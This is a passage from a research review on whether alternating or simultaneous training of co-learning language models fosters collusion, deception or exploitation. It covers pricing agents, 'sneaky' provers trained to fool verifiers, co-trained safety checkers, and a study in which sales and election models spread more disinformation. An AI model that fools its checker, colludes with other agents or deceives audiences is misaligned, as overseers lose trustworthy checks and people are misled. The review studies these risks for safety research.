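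Agents can also adapt to each other without any change to their weights, by reading each other's output. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) models this process with two simplified language models that take turns, each response acting like a gradient step. If their goals conflict, both generally fall short of them, by different amounts. Under some conditions, one reaches its goal exactly and the other does not. This resembles exploitation, but the paper models only turn-taking, so it cannot show whether simultaneous responses would be fairer.

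### Training language models together

Developers also train teams of language models with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Most research on this training concerns agents that share a goal, such as solving a maths problem, and measures how well the team performs rather than whether its members collude.

*SWIRL* (2025) compares the schedules most directly. It trains a "Navigator" and an "Interactor" to operate a phone's interface together. Normally, the Navigator trains first in each round, and the Interactor then trains with the updated Navigator. In the parallel variant, each agent trains with a copy of the other from the start of the round. Parallel training did as well as sequential training or better. But because each agent's partner stays fixed for the whole round, this is a weaker form of simultaneous training than two Q-learners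 updating after every price they set.

*Speculate While You Reason* (2026) reports the opposite result. An agent solves tasks by calling software tools, and a "speculator" learns to predict its next call. When the researchers mixed updates to the agent with updates to the speculator, training collapsed early. Alternating blocks of updates preserved the agent's performance while the speculator improved. The speculator seems to need several consecutive updates to catch up with the agent's current behavior.

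The optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the weights, may have contributed to the collapse along with the moving target. Both kinds of update go through the same optimiser, which carries over momentum from earlier steps, so the two training goals may have interfered with each other. In support of this, alternation worked less well when the researchers did not reset the optimiser at each switch. Sellers with separate networks would not have this problem.

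Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained one agent to plan a solution and another to work it out. The agents took turns learning when they had separate weights, but when they shared weights, each update changed both, as in self-play. On a small training set of 133 maths problems, both versions eventually solved nearly all of them, but the shared version learned noticeably faster. Because Wan and colleagues changed the schedule and the weight sharing together, their experiment doesn't show whether simultaneous updating alone sped up learning.

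Some researchers choose a schedule without testing the alternative. Li, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *EviDARL*, write that simultaneous updates are unstable, and they take turns training an agent that extracts evidence from tables and one that answers questions. This alternating reinforcement learning raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3 percent, after initial training on worked examples, to 67.8 percent. They mainly compare the result with that initial training and with a single model doing both jobs, so the gain shows that the extra training helped but not that simultaneous updates would have done worse.

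*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for training the agents in such teams in turn. If two agents share a reward, improving one while the other stays fixed cannot lower that reward. If the reward has an upper limit, alternating these improvements must eventually bring it to a stable level. The argument assumes that every training step is a real improvement, and the stable level need not be the best one.

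The argument also fails when each agent has its own reward. In the two-price market, a seller that learns to undercut raises its own profit but lowers the pair's total, which falls again when its rival learns to respond. If a developer instead rewarded both sellers for their combined profit, the argument would apply, and each training turn would move prices towards the monopoly level or leave them unchanged. The reward could therefore matter more than the training schedule.

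### Checkers that learn with the models they check

When a checker trains together with the model it checks, the model may gain by misleading it. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains one agent to answer users and another to give feedback on the safety of those answers. The paper describes "alternating policy gradient steps", but both agents update in every training step, using conversations they produced beforehand. Neither responds to the other's newest version, so this counts as simultaneous training in this report. The two agents work towards the same goal, and the method does not test whether they would learn to collude in letting bad answers through.

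*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a prover and a verifier with conflicting goals. The prover tries to convince the verifier to accept a claim, whether or not it is true, and the verifier tries to judge correctly. The outcome can depend on which of them commits to a strategy first.

Suppose 60 percent of claims are true, and only true claims have valid proofs. If the verifier commits first to accepting only claims with valid proofs, the prover's best response is to prove every true claim, and the verifier is always right. If the prover commits first, it can refuse to give any proofs. The verifier then does best by accepting every claim, since most are true, but it is wrong 40 percent of the time. The prover prefers this outcome because the verifier accepts all claims instead of only 60 percent of them. Anil and colleagues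 therefore favour verifier-first games over prover-first ones.

The verifier acts as a leader only if training selects its rule based on how the prover will later respond. Updating the verifier first does not create this kind of commitment if it only learns to judge the prover's current answers. One way to approximate commitment is to let the prover adapt fully after each small change to the verifier, then reward the verifier based on the results, as with the slower agent in the leader–follower pricing example.

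Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to school maths problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions, then trained provers against it. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier also learned from the sneaky solutions. This method alternates training in long turns and reuses stored examples from past opponents.

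Over the rounds of alternating training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues compared the rounds only with one another, not with simultaneous training, so the experiment does not show whether alternating was necessary for these results.

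### Learning to win over an audience or a rival

Deception can also develop when models are trained to win over an audience instead of a checker. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Gain from training | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
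| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misleading content increased even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. This is evidence that rewarding a model for success with an audience can make it less honest. It is weaker evidence that competition between learners has this effect, because a single seller rewarded for sales might learn to exaggerate too. El and Zou did not compare update schedules.

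Timing has a clearer role in opponent shaping, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested on pairs of language models. Such methods let the opponent update several times before the shaper does, so that the shaper's reward includes the effects of its behaviour on the opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, the shaper steered its opponent towards behaviour that the shaper could exploit. In cooperative games, it helped both agents coordinate and earn more. The study does not isolate how much the unequal update schedule contributed to these results.

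### The missing comparison

Some studies vary the training schedule and others measure collusion or deception, but none isolates the schedule's effect on either.

| Work | Does it vary the update schedule? | Does it measure collusion, deception or exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues; Garra | No, the weights are fixed | Yes, prices and profits |
| Bichler and colleagues | Only how often agents decide, along with other features | Yes, prices and profit shares |
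| Nakamura and colleagues; Zeng and Rudzicz | No, the weights are fixed | Yes, actions, messages and acceptance of tools |
| *SWIRL*; *Speculate While You Reason* | Yes | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Yes, together with weight sharing | No |
| Anil and colleagues | It varies who commits first | Yes, whether the verifier judges correctly |
| Kirchner and colleagues; El and Zou | No | Yes, misleading solutions or messages |

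There seems to be no controlled comparison of alternating and simultaneous training for language models that could gain from collusion. An experiment could place two copies of one model in the standard market, each with its own weights and rewarded only for its own profit. In one version, both would update after every batch of rounds. In others, they would take turns, with each turn lasting either one update or until the learner's profit stopped rising. In another, they would train against stored versions of each other. Every version would need the same prompts, information, number of updates and amount of experience.

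The choice of model and prompt matters because it affects the starting prices. With Fish and colleagues' first prompt, GPT-4 already earned nearly monopoly profits, so training could hardly have raised them. With the second prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 started close to the Nash price, which leaves room for collusion to develop. An untrained pair would show how prices change during a run without any updates. A third pair, in which only one agent trains, would show how much of any increase comes from learning to exploit the other model's existing habits.

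A language model with frozen weights still adjusts its prices in response to what its rival does. The learning agent might therefore learn to lead its frozen partner towards higher prices, or to extort it, as the sequence models trained in a mixed pool did. After training, the researchers could pair agents from different runs to see whether any collusion depends on a particular partner, and apply the retraining test to see whether it depends on a strategy that a rival could exploit.

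The same design would work for a model and its checker. The model would earn a reward whenever the checker approved its answer, and the checker would earn one for judging correctly. Both schedules would use the same questions and the same amount of training, and the main measure would be the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. A second version could reward both for approvals, which would show whether the two settle into producing and approving wrong answers sooner with simultaneous updates than with alternating ones.
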